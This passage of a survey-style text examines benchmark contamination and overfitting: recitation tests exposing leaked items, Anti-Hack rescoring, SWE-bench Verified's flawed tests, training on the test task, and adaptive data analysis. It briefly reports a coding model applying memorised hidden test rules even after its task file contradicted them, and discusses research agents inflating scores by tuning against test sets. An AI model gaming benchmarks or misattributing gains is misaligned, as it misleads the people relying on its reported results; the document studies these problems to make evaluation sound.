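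They take these drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points as a sign that the models may have overfitted to the familiar tasks. This is plausible, but an extra requirement also gives an agent one more thing to get wrong, even if it has never seen the original task. Separating the effect of overfitting from that of added difficulty would require results on both versions from people or from a model known not to have seen the original tasks. The 2.5-point difference between the drops also doesn't show that Kimi overfitted more than DeepSeek, because it amounts to about two of the 89 tasks.

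### Benchmaxxing and benchleaking

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* distinguishes two practices that people often confuse. "Benchmaxxing" means optimizing a system for a particular benchmark without training on its test items, for instance by generating similar problems, tuning the system to the answer format or guessing what the grader rewards. "Benchleaking" means that test items enter the training data, so the score reflects recall. The paper proposes treating a high score that does not transfer to altered or newly written items as evidence of benchmaxxing, and a model's reproduction of test items that were not in its input as evidence of benchleaking.

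The terms "benchleaking" and "benchmaxxing" both leave out choosing between training recipes by their test scores. This is not benchleaking because no test item enters the training data, and it is not benchmaxxing because the paper's definition excludes using the test set. The definition of benchmaxxing also includes practice on similar problems, and some of what a system learns that way may well transfer.

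To find leaked items, the researchers used a recitation test on base models, which are language models that have had pretraining but not the later stages of training. They gave each model a few solved examples followed by one test question. They then let it keep writing to a fixed length, where the software would normally stop it after its answer. A base model will usually go on to produce more questions and answers in the same format. A program compared this extra text with the test set, excluding the question and examples the model had been given.

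Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered a question from the MMLU algebra test and then wrote out the next three questions in order, with their options and correct answers. On the programming test HumanEval, it reproduced the problems that followed and their reference solutions, including the typo "examble" in one of them. Chance might explain a question that resembles a test item, but not the same typo in the same place.

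An item counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any options or accompanying passage, and the reference answer, apart from differences in capitals and spacing. The researchers tested four public base models on 20 benchmarks. These are the shares of leaked items on seven of them:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
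| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| MATH-500 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| WinoGrande | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |

The figures for WinoGrande are a false alarm, as the paper explains. WinoGrande tests whether a model can interpret ambiguous pronouns, and its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model that has just read one sentence can write the other without having seen it before.

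The test misses contamination more often than it reports it falsely. On HumanEval+, which has the same questions as HumanEval, ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the questions but only 6.1% of the items by the strict rule, because HumanEval+ has its own reference solutions. A model that learned the items in shuffled order might also recite few of them, so a zero in the table does not prove that the training data was clean. The percentages are not comparable between benchmarks, since the researchers let the models write up to 4,096 tokens after a GPQA question but only 256 after an MMLU question.

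### The Anti-Hack score

The researchers then calculated what they call an Anti-Hack score, in which every leaked item counts as wrong and the total number of items stays the same. These are the averages over the 20 benchmarks:

| Model | Original score | Anti-Hack score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 | 16.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 | 5.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 | 1.3 |
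| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 | 1.5 |

ERNIE goes from first place to last, and Hy3 takes the lead. The paper calls the measure conservative. It heavily penalizes a model with many leaked items because it gives no credit for those items, even the ones the model could have answered without having seen them. ERNIE's HumanEval score falls from 100% to 3.7%, which is not a realistic estimate of how well it can program.

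The same published figures also give ERNIE's score on only the items it did not recite:

| Benchmark | All items | Anti-Hack | Unrecited items only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 98.6% | 14.2% | about 97% |
| GSM8K | 91.2% | 17.2% | about 86% |
| GPQA-Main | 59.2% | 32.8% | about 50% |

On GPQA-Main the other three models scored between 47.5% and 50.9%, so ERNIE's whole lead there came from items it could recite. On most of the other benchmarks the difference is small. If the recited items are dropped instead of marked wrong, ERNIE's average falls by only about one point and it stays in first place. The paper's new ranking therefore depends on assuming that the model could not have solved any of the leaked items.

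However, dropping the recited items is probably too lenient. A model that can recite 80% of GSM8K has very likely seen the rest, and may remember answers it did not write out. ERNIE's true ability lies somewhere between the results of the two calculations, which are far apart, and only a test on new items could narrow the range.

### Hidden test rules

Coding agents can also reveal what they remember by following rules that aren't in their instructions. On Terminal-Bench, a test of work at the command line, an agent receives written instructions and hidden tests check the result. Schaeffer and Räuker (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules*, looked for cases in which the agent stated a rule that appeared only in the hidden tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro did this in 23.3% of its attempts and that its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did.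 When the researchers edited a task file to contradict such a rule, K3.1 Pro kept applying the old rule.

*Benchleaking* repeated the first part on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with one attempt per task and a language model as judge. While solving tasks normally, K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 for K3. When the researchers wrote the opening of each model's reasoning so that the model began by listing the instructions it had received, K3.1 Pro listed such rules on 34 of 66 tasks and K3 on 6.

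Some of these could be good guesses. In one task, K3.1 Pro had to harmonize a melody in the style of a Bach chorale, and it listed the ranges of all four voices as the hidden tests define them. The task never mentioned ranges, but harmony textbooks do, and an agent that knows music might add them unprompted. The experiment with the contradictory file is harder to explain this way, since an agent that was filling a gap with common practice should drop that practice when the task says otherwise. The experiment also tests the agent's usefulness, because an agent that keeps to common practice anyway would not give an engineer something unusual when asked for it.

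### Why OpenAI gave up on a benchmark

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from public software projects. Each comes with hidden tests written for the fix that a human programmer originally made. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems had limited progress.

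OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve reliably in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw was a test that required a particular implementation. In one case the tests imported a function, `get_annotation`, whose name is not in the problem description, so a correct fix that used a different name failed. Other tests checked for features that the description did not specify.

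The flawed problems come to about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. A system that knew only the descriptions could score at most about 84% if it failed all the flawed problems. Near that limit, remembering the original fix especially helps, because it supplies details that the descriptions leave out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't mention, along with the software version that introduced it.

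OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns, looking for signs that they had memorized it. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the text for at least some problems. OpenAI concluded that further gains increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. The probe supports this only in part, because the published examples show that the models had memorized some problems but don't show how much this raised their scores.

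New items do not stay new for long once they are public and developers care about the score. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement after finding fewer and milder signs of contamination in it. Later that year, *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* listed DeepSWE among the contenders to replace the whole SWE-bench family, including SWE-Bench Pro. DeepSWE then became the familiar benchmark that MaxxBench alters.

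### Leaked items that teach something

The same leaked items can produce both memorization and learning, which were competing explanations in the tests on new items so far. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) deliberately leaked test items into training data. They trained two versions of each of four small models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on a further 25 billion tokens. For one version, they included five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP tests in the first 2 billion tokens.

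The contaminated models' scores jumped, then fell back to about the clean models' level as training continued. The researchers then gave both copies the same clean post-training on the benchmarks' official training splits. They used either supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked solutions, or reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and a program rewards correct answers. After either method, the contaminated models were ahead again, by more than 2 points in nearly every case and by up to 4, so they had retained something that their scores before post-training did not show.

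The methods differed on tests that the researchers had not leaked. These were GSMPlus, for mathematics, and HumanEval, for programming. After supervised fine-tuning, contamination brought almost no extra advantage on them. After reinforcement learning, the contaminated models did better there too, though by less than on the leaked tests. For mathematics, the researchers measured the part that did not transfer as

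$$d = \Delta_{\text{GSM8K}} - \Delta_{\text{GSMPlus}},$$

where each $\Delta$ is the contaminated model's score minus the clean model's. With supervised fine-tuning, $d$ grew with the size of the model. With reinforcement learning it shrank, so the larger models turned more of the leaked material into general ability.

Part of the advantage after reinforcement learning was real by the criterion of new items, even though it came from leaked test items. The size of that part is uncertain. GSMPlus consists of edited GSM8K problems, so remembering the originals would help a model on it. The leaked items also used the same prompt as the evaluation, which the researchers suspect helped. The differences are small, too. The 95% margin on the difference between two independent scores on GSM8K's 1,319 questions is between 2.3 and 3.8 points for accuracies from 10% to 90%. HumanEval provides better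 evidence, because it is not made from MBPP and showed the same pattern.

### When equal scores mislead

Equal scores on old and new items can hide overfitting. If overfitting added 5 points to a system's score on the old items, and the new items happen to be 5 points easier, the two scores will match.

Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, examine this in a related setting, where researchers try to suppress a contaminated model's memories and restore the performance of a clean one. For each question $q$, let $\Delta(q)$ be the treated model's chance of solving it minus the clean model's. The usual measure averages these differences over the $N$ questions and then drops the sign. Hou and colleagues first drop the sign and then average:

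$$\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_q \Delta(q)\right| \quad \text{versus} \quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_q |\Delta(q)|.$$

Suppose the treated model is 20 points too likely to solve half the questions and 20 points not likely enough to solve the rest. The usual measure gives zero because the differences cancel out, even though the treatment has not restored the model on any question. Their measure gives 20 points. They also group the questions by difficulty, because a weak model fails many questions whatever anyone does to it, and those questions pull the average difference towards zero. In their experiments, earlier methods of suppressing memories worked much less well than the usual measure had suggested.

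When each new item is an altered version of an old one, an evaluator can subtract the score on the original from the score on the altered version. A rebuilt test has unrelated items that can't be paired this way, but the evaluator can still compare scores by topic and difficulty. This would reveal a system that had improved at algebra and become worse at geometry.

Equal scores may also mean only that the new items are too similar to the old ones. This may have been true of the two halves of the murder-mystery benchmark in the experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues.

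### How widely to draw the task

Whether a gain survives on new items depends on which items count as the same kind as the old ones, and the old test doesn't define that. For SWE-bench Verified, the narrowest set is other problems from the same 12 Python projects. A wider set is bugs from any public project, and the widest is software engineering as people practise it. A system could keep its whole gain on the first set, half of it on the second and almost none on the third.

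The research group Epoch AI points out that the benchmark is narrow. Engineers estimated that 39% of its problems would take someone familiar with the code less than 15 minutes, and another 52% less than an hour. Only three of the 500 would take more than four hours. An agent might therefore get much better at new problems drawn in the same way without getting better at long projects.

The grading rule also narrows the task. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organization that measures AI abilities, had maintainers of software projects review code that had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have rejected much of it. METR adds that the comparison with people is unequal, since the models had one attempt and human programmers usually revise their work after feedback. New problems with the same kind of automatic test would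 not have revealed the maintainers' objections, because code can pass new tests and still be code that nobody wants to maintain.

A claim of a real gain is therefore incomplete until it names the population of items it covers. Developers can show that a system is "better at fixing small bugs in Python projects" with a few hundred new bugs, but to show that it is "better at programming" they need new items that differ from the old ones in length, language and grading method.

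### A reserve for research agents

The operator of a research agent needs items that the agent has never scored against. Vrdoljak and colleagues published 24 of their 100 tasks and held back the other 76, and an operator can divide a private collection in the same way. The agent works with the open items. The operator keeps the rest, along with their graders, on a machine that the agent cannot reach, and tests both the starting version and the final one on the held-back items.

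A reserve has to be large enough for the gains it is supposed to confirm. If two versions each solve between half and four-fifths of the tasks, and their results have a correlation of 0.5, one run on each of 76 tasks gives a 95% margin of error of about 9 to 11 points on the difference between them. Repeated runs reduce the part of this margin due to the system's randomness, but not the part due to having only 76 tasks. Confirming a gain of one point would take more than 6,000 tasks. Many of an agent's individual changes have effects smaller than one point, so the operator will usually have to test them together.

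Writing thousands of items by hand is expensive, and language models can now do some of the work. *BenchEvolver* (2026) describes a method that turns existing programming problems into harder ones. With GPT-5.4-mini generating the problems, the method produced a harder version of 45 out of 65 problems, and 97.7% of its output was valid. Because the new problems are meant to be harder, a lower score on them is expected and does not by itself show overfitting. The operator should also keep the generator hidden from the agent, which could otherwise use it to produce practice problems that closely match the reserve.

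Altering familiar items is an easy extra check. The operator can change one requirement, such as a file name or a unit, in a few tasks that the agent has worked on for a long time, and see whether the final system follows the new instruction or the old one. The operator should not return scores on the reserve to the agent, because that would turn the reserve into a second validation set.

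## Training for the kind of task that the test contains

A system can pass an overlap check, keep its whole gain on new items and still lead a rival only because its developers prepared it better for that kind of test. They might have trained it on the benchmark's public training split or on thousands of other questions in the same format. Neither practice uses test items, and people disagree about whether either is wrong, although both fall under what critics call benchmaxxing.

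*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) defines "training on the test task" as any practice that uses knowledge of the evaluation during training. The developers of Qwen and Olmo 1.7 added instruction data (requests paired with good responses) to their pretraining text. The StableLM 2 developers rewrote some of their text to look more like question answering. The Gemma and Llama 3 teams chose their mixtures of training text by testing candidate mixtures on benchmarks, so the benchmarks influenced the training even if nobody wrote practice questions.

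Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that training a model for the kind of task a test contains is not malpractice. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token, while users want it to answer questions and solve problems, and much ordinary engineering aims to close that gap. They also doubt that anyone could enforce a ban on such training, because outsiders can rarely tell what a model was trained on. They object to comparing models with different amounts of preparation, because the difference in scores then reflects both ability and preparation.

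### Newer models against older ones

To measure the effect, they tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K. They estimated each model's pretraining computation as $C \approx 6PD$, where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. They divided the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after, because technical reports began to mention the practices above at about that time. Moving the date by a few months did not change the findings.

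Newer models often use more computation, which raises scores by itself. The researchers separated the two effects with a regression:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon$$

Here $A$ is a model's accuracy and $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25% on MMLU's four-option questions. Accuracy stays at $r$ until the logarithm of the computation reaches $c_e$, then rises with slope $\alpha$. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, and $\epsilon$ is noise. $\theta$ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same computation, and it was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

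They then trained every model on the same practice questions before testing it again. The practice set was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems from two public collections for GSM8K. Each model went through the data three times. The newer models improved comparatively little, while many older ones rose from chance by ten points or more. In the new regression, $\theta$ was small and not statistically significant on either benchmark. The newer models may still have a small real advantage, but not most of the original 7 and 19 points.

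The researchers also produced such a gap on purpose. They trained some copies of the older models for one pass through the practice data and left other copies unchanged. The trained copies outscored the unchanged ones by slightly more than the newer models had outscored the older ones. Training both groups further on the practice data removed the difference.

Another experiment changed only the format of the questions. MMLU lists four answers and asks for a letter. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, usually use a "cloze" format, in which the software compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the text of each answer, without showing the model a list of options. In that format, newer models had no significant lead on ARC or HellaSwag. When the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format, a lead appeared that was about as large as the one on MMLU. The lead on MMLU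 disappeared when its questions were put in the cloze format. Memorized MMLU questions could not easily explain this pattern, since the lead depended on the format rather than the benchmark. The newer models had mostly become better at multiple choice, and for the same computation they seemed to know little more than the older ones.

The 19 points on GSM8K are harder to interpret, because there is no comparable change of format that would separate mathematical skill from familiarity with the test. A model that trains on hundreds of thousands of problems probably learns some mathematics. The equal scores after this training show that the older models could catch up with little extra training, but they don't show that the newer models lacked the skill before.

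### Rankings and sudden abilities

Equal preparation also changed the order of the models. On GSM8K, the 56 models moved by an average of 7.7 places and a maximum of 21. On MMLU, the average was 4.8 places and the maximum was 16. The Qwen 1.5 models had looked better than the Llama 2 and Pythia models at every level of computation, but after equal preparation all three families followed nearly the same curve. The researchers also compared the best score available for each amount of computation before and after November 2023. Equal preparation reduced the apparent progress to about a sixth of its original size.

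The same effect is also relevant to emergent abilities, which small models seem to lack entirely and which appear rather suddenly in larger ones. A small model that cannot handle lettered options will score about 25% on MMLU however many of the facts it knows. If larger models learn the format from ordinary web text, their scores will jump at a certain size, and the jump will look like a gain in knowledge.

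Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this by measuring the older models repeatedly during practice. Without practice, MMLU scores began to rise at about $10^{22}$ operations, the scale of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. After 64,000 practice questions, they began to rise at about $6 \times 10^{20}$ operations, roughly one-seventeenth as many, which is the scale of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of computation explained 63% of the variation in accuracy before practice and 95% after it.

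The jump on MMLU remained when the researchers used the Brier score, which takes account of the probability that a model assigns to each option. This counts against an earlier explanation for emergence, that accuracy gives no credit for almost choosing the right answer. Forecasters may therefore learn little from small models' flat scores about what slightly more training would bring out of them.

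### How two models change places

Suppose two models take a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Model A has learned the answers to 600 and has been trained heavily on the format, so it picks the right letter for 540 of them. Model B has learned 700 answers but has had little training on the format, so it picks the right letter for only 420. Both guess on the remaining questions and get a quarter of those right.

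| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers known | 600 | 700 |
| Known answers given correctly before practice | 540 | 420 |
| Lucky guesses before practice | 115 | 145 |
| **Score before practice** | **65.5%** | **56.5%** |
| Known answers given correctly after practice | 600 | 700 |
| Lucky guesses after practice | 100 | 75 |
| **Score after practice** | **70.0%** | **77.5%** |

Model A leads by 9 points at first. After both models are trained until they never confuse the answer letters, which teaches them no new facts, model B leads by 7.5 points. Model A is the better choice for answering multiple-choice questions with no further training, but model B is better for someone who plans to train the model for their own task or who cares about what it knows.

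### Train-before-Test

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, turned this adjustment into a general method and applied it to 24 benchmarks and 61 models, which came from six families and had at most 14 billion parameters. For each benchmark, they trained every model on the training split for five passes at each of three learning rates, chose the version that did best on a validation set, and ran the test on that version. This left 1,464 fine-tuned models, one for each pairing of a model with a benchmark.

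They wanted to know whether different benchmarks would then rank the models in the same order. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which considers every possible pair of models:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs ranked in the same order} - \text{pairs ranked in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Without preparation, it averaged 0.52 over all pairs of benchmarks. After equal preparation it averaged 0.76, and it rose for 274 of the 276 pairs. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks ranked a pair of models in opposite orders in 24% of cases before preparation and 12% after. Between the two mathematics benchmarks, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

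The largest changes came on tests with unusual formats. NQ-Open consists of factual questions that the model must answer in its own words, while most of the other benchmarks are multiple choice. After preparation, its average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Qwen1.5-14B rose from about 50th to about 14th on NQ-Open, and Pythia-12B fell from about 23rd to about 33rd. Testing without preparation had therefore underrated the Qwen model on NQ-Open, whereas on MMLU and GSM8K it had underrated the Pythia models.

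The order of the models after fine-tuning seems to reflect something they already had. The perplexity of the base models, which measures how badly they predict ordinary text, predicted how well they did after fine-tuning. More agreement between rankings would not by itself show that the rankings are more accurate, because fine-tuning could have pushed all the models into one order for reasons unrelated to their quality.

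That something may be mostly the scale of their pretraining. After equal preparation, a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores across all the models and 93% within one family. Since the models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, large ones will usually beat small ones on any test for which all have been prepared. It would take a study of similarly sized models to show how well the method distinguishes models of similar ability, which is usually what a buyer needs.

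The choice of benchmarks may also have helped. The researchers needed at least 1,000 training examples per benchmark, and they excluded six for anomalies such as fine-tuning that failed to improve more than a fifth of the models. Most of the remaining 24 are multiple-choice tests. The result may not extend to long programming tasks, for which suitable training data may be scarce or belong to one company. Developers also sell models as released, and Zhang and colleagues accept that direct testing remains the way to assess a model that is ready for use.

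### A narrow claim and a broad claim

The remaining dispute is whether narrow preparation counts as progress. Many engineers regard it as their job. According to the RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture on testing language models, developers choose the mixture of training data, the training settings and which version to release based on benchmark numbers. If a customer wants a model that reads invoices, nobody objects when the developer trains it on invoices.

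Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* openly describes such a system. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver sees a few examples of a rule applied to coloured grids and must apply it to another grid. Vakde trained a small model from scratch on only these puzzles, including the worked examples in the evaluation puzzles but not the answers to those puzzles. Training took an hour and a half on one graphics card. Vakde wanted to find out how much a model can learn from very little data, and the chart of results compares the model only with systems that train on the test puzzles in a similar way. The post's subtitle adds that the model beats many large language models. This is a fair claim about ARC scores, but it doesn't imply that the model can do anything else that they do.

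In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) argue that a benchmark cannot support claims about "language understanding" in general, because it is a finite collection that somebody chose. This is a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. They compare general-purpose benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to contain everything in the world. After touring its rooms, the visitor opens a door labelled "Everything Else" and finds himself outside. In *Measuring what matters*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences and found very few that evaluated AI abilities rigorously.

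Reuel (2025), in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, gives the example of a claimed 87% on "graduate-level reasoning". The figure comes from GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in three sciences. Reuel says that the questions do not test reasoning at all. That is debatable, but even if every question required reasoning, good results in three sciences would not show how well a model reasons about a contract or a budget. Training on thousands of similar science questions makes the score an even weaker guide to other tasks, because the model can improve on GPQA without improving elsewhere.

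The engineers and the critics can both be right, because a model can answer 87% of one kind of question correctly after training on similar ones without reasoning like a graduate student. A fresh sample of those questions can confirm the 87%, but the claim that the model reasons like a graduate student covers many tasks that the test does not contain. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo describes a policy researcher and a machine-learning researcher who, for this reason, cannot persuade each other. One wants a benchmark to certify that a system is ready for use, and the other wants it to guide development.

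The two claims are easily confused because people publicly cite the same score as evidence for both. Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems mentions technology executives who recite their company's MMLU score to shareholders. MMLU is a multiple-choice test, and shareholders presumably have little interest in that task itself.

Equal preparation makes comparisons between models fairer, but it does not justify broader claims about what the models can do. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues draw an analogy with the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers did not ban such training, and it became a normal part of the sport. The analogy fits competition between models well, but people usually run a benchmark to learn about something else, whereas an Olympic race is held for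 its own sake. If every model practises multiple choice, the ranking becomes fairer, but the score still partly reflects skill at multiple choice.

### Rankings as the product of a benchmark

Hardt remains critical of benchmarks but does not want to abandon them. Quanta Magazine's introduction to its interview with him, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), reports that he considers them "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning".

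Hardt's book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, which shares its title with his earlier essay, appeared in October 2026. According to Princeton University Press's description, he finds that model rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks. He explains why in his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. The order of the models usually carried over from one image dataset to another, as it did on the rebuilt ImageNet test, even though their accuracy did not. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset meant to differ from ImageNet as much as possible except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

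In that experiment every design learned from the same data, which is an important condition for stable rankings. Language models don't meet it, because they are trained on different data, most of it undisclosed. Fine-tuning them all on the same task data partly restores the condition. On this view, preparation does little harm to the ranking if it raises every score by 10 points, but can spoil it if only one model's score rises. Those 10 points still matter to a buyer who needs to know whether a model makes errors in 5% or 15% of cases.

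### What an agent should disclose and match

If a research agent is allowed to train on public splits and similar problems, whoever assigns the work should say so. The agent should not credit a new method with gains that came from the practice data. Suppose it changes a model's training algorithm and also adds mathematics problems to the training data, and the score rises from 80% to 86%. It should also run the old algorithm with the same problems. If that version scores 85%, the practice data accounts for 5 of the 6 points, and on a test of 1,000 items the remaining point could easily be luck.

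An agent that searches for better training data can make this mistake without deliberately adding practice problems. If it keeps whichever web text raises a benchmark score, it will tend to select text that resembles the benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that this explains part of the success of "high-quality" datasets. They note that the best dataset in one competition came from a filter that used a popular post-training dataset as its model of good text. An agent can check for this by taking the models trained on the old and new data, fine-tuning both on the same task examples, and comparing them again. If the advantage disappears, it probably came from preparation for the task, which a short round of fine-tuning could have provided with less compute.

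Comparisons with rival systems need the same care. Going by published scores in September 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was better at agentic coding than GPT-6 and far better than Fable 5.1. Marie doubted this, and her complaint about undisclosed test settings was about these scores. An agent that cannot give a rival system the same preparation should state the difference next to the two scores, or follow Vakde and compare only with systems prepared in a similar way.

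An agent's record should list the public splits and practice problems it used, any text it rewrote into the test's format, and every benchmark whose scores influenced the choice of data. Developers have often disclosed much less. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) examined 30 models in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* and found that the developers of only 9 had reported overlap with test data. Even those reports may not cover training on the test task, which can happen without any overlap. An agent can keep the fuller record automatically, since it already logs each change it makes.

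## How many times a test set can be consulted: the theory of adaptive data analysis

A team that keeps every test item out of its training data and avoids practice on similar problems can still overfit to a test by scoring many versions of its model and keeping the best one. How much this can inflate the score depends on when the team chose the versions. If it chose them all before seeing any results, a short formula limits the error to a modest amount. The formula fails once the team makes adaptive queries, which means using earlier scores to choose the next version to test on the same items. Hill climbing consists almost entirely of adaptive queries. Since 2014, researchers in adaptive data analysis have been working out which guarantees still hold for such queries and how a test's owner can restore others.

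### Versions fixed in advance

Take one version $f$ that the team chose before anyone drew the test items. Its measured error rate $R_S[f]$ is the average of $n$ independent results, each 0 or 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard theorem about such averages, limits the chance that it lies more than a margin $\alpha$ from the true error rate $R[f]$:

$$\Pr\left(|R_S[f] - R[f]| > \alpha\right) \le 2e^{-2n\alpha^2}.$$

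If the team fixes $k$ versions in advance, the chance that at least one score is that far off is at most the sum of the $k$ separate chances, or $2ke^{-2n\alpha^2}$. Statisticians call this step the union bound. Let $\delta$ be the risk of error that the team will accept. Setting the sum equal to $\delta$ and solving for the margin gives

$$\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 items, 1,000 versions and a risk of 5%, the logarithm is about 10.6 and the margin is $\sqrt{10.6/20{,}000}$, or 2.3 percentage points. The margin holds for all thousand scores at once, so the team can pick the best version and still trust its score to within 2.3 points. The margin would be 1.4 points for a single version and 3.0 points for a million.

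### Where the proof breaks

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, treat a developer as a function $\mathcal{A}$ that turns past results into the next version. If $H_{t-1}$ stands for every version submitted before round $t$, together with its returned score, then

$$f_t = \mathcal{A}(H_{t-1}).$$

The scores depend on which items are in the test, so $f_t$ does too. Hoeffding's inequality applies only to a version chosen independently of the items, so it doesn't apply to any $f_t$ after the first. The union bound is still valid, but Hoeffding's inequality no longer bounds the probabilities it adds up for these later versions.

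Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, give a simple example of how much error one adaptive step can cause. An analyst has $n$ items, each described by $d$ numbers that are pure noise with a true average of zero. The analyst asks whether each number averages above or below zero in the sample, gives it a positive or negative weight to match, and then asks for the average of the weighted combination. The true answer is zero, but the sample gives about $\sqrt{2d/(\pi n)}$, which is 0.8 standard deviations when there are as many numbers as items. This happens because each number's sample average differs slightly from zero by chance, and the weights make these differences add up instead of canceling out.

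One way to repair the proof is to count every version the team might have submitted, not just those it did. A score on 10,000 items can take 10,001 values. If the team's way of responding to scores is fixed in advance, its second version is one of 10,001 possibilities and its third is one of about 100 million. These possibilities are all fixed before anyone draws the items, so the union bound can cover them. But the resulting margin is too wide to be useful: about 21 points for 100 versions and 68 for 1,000.

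A better proof would not much reduce the size of the test set needed when queries are answered with plain averages. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) describes an analyst who, after about $\alpha^2 n$ such queries, can find a query whose answer is wrong by $\alpha$. To be safe against this analyst, the test set has to grow in proportion to the number of queries.

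### Differential privacy as a safeguard

The textbook remedy is to test each new version on fresh items, but 10,000 items split among 1,000 versions leaves ten each. Testing in batches makes better use of the items. If the team tests 100 versions at a time, sees no scores until a batch is complete, and gives each of the ten batches its own 1,000 items, the margin for all 1,000 versions is about 7.3 points.

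Dwork and colleagues found another remedy in research on privacy. A randomized procedure $M$ is differentially private if replacing any one item in its dataset hardly changes the probability of any result. For datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one item, and any set of results $O$,

$$\Pr[M(S) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(S') \in O].$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, one item can change the probability by about 1%. A looser definition also allows a small additional change. The usual way to meet the definition is to add random noise to each answer. Cryptographers invented it to protect people whose records are in a database, but it also limits overfitting, because a version can't overfit to the particular items in the test if no answer depended much on any of them.

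Statisticians already knew that a learning method generalizes well if changing one data point barely changes its output. Older definitions of this stability did not cover a developer who then uses the output in unpredictable ways. Differential privacy does, because it has two properties. Anything a developer computes from private answers alone is also private, whatever the method, and the privacy losses of successive answers add up at a known rate, even if each query depends on earlier answers. According to *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017), these properties let researchers build differentially private procedures from modules.

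Bassily and colleagues proved the strongest version of the link between privacy and overfitting. If the answers stay within $\alpha$ of the scores on the test set and the total privacy loss is about $\alpha$, the answers also stay within a constant multiple of $\alpha$ of the true values.

A rough calculation gives the required test size. The losses from $k$ small, noisy answers add up to about $\sqrt{k}$ times the loss from one, so the loss from each answer can be at most $\alpha/\sqrt{k}$. One item can change a score by $1/n$, and hiding this change takes noise of about $(1/n) \div (\alpha/\sqrt{k})$, or $\sqrt{k}/(n\alpha)$. The noise must stay below $\alpha$, so $n$ must be at least about $\sqrt{k}/\alpha^2$. The earlier result by Dwork and colleagues had $\alpha^{2.5}$ in place of $\alpha^2$, so for a margin of one point, the improvement reduces the required test size by a factor of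 ten.

The table leaves out constants and most logarithmic factors.

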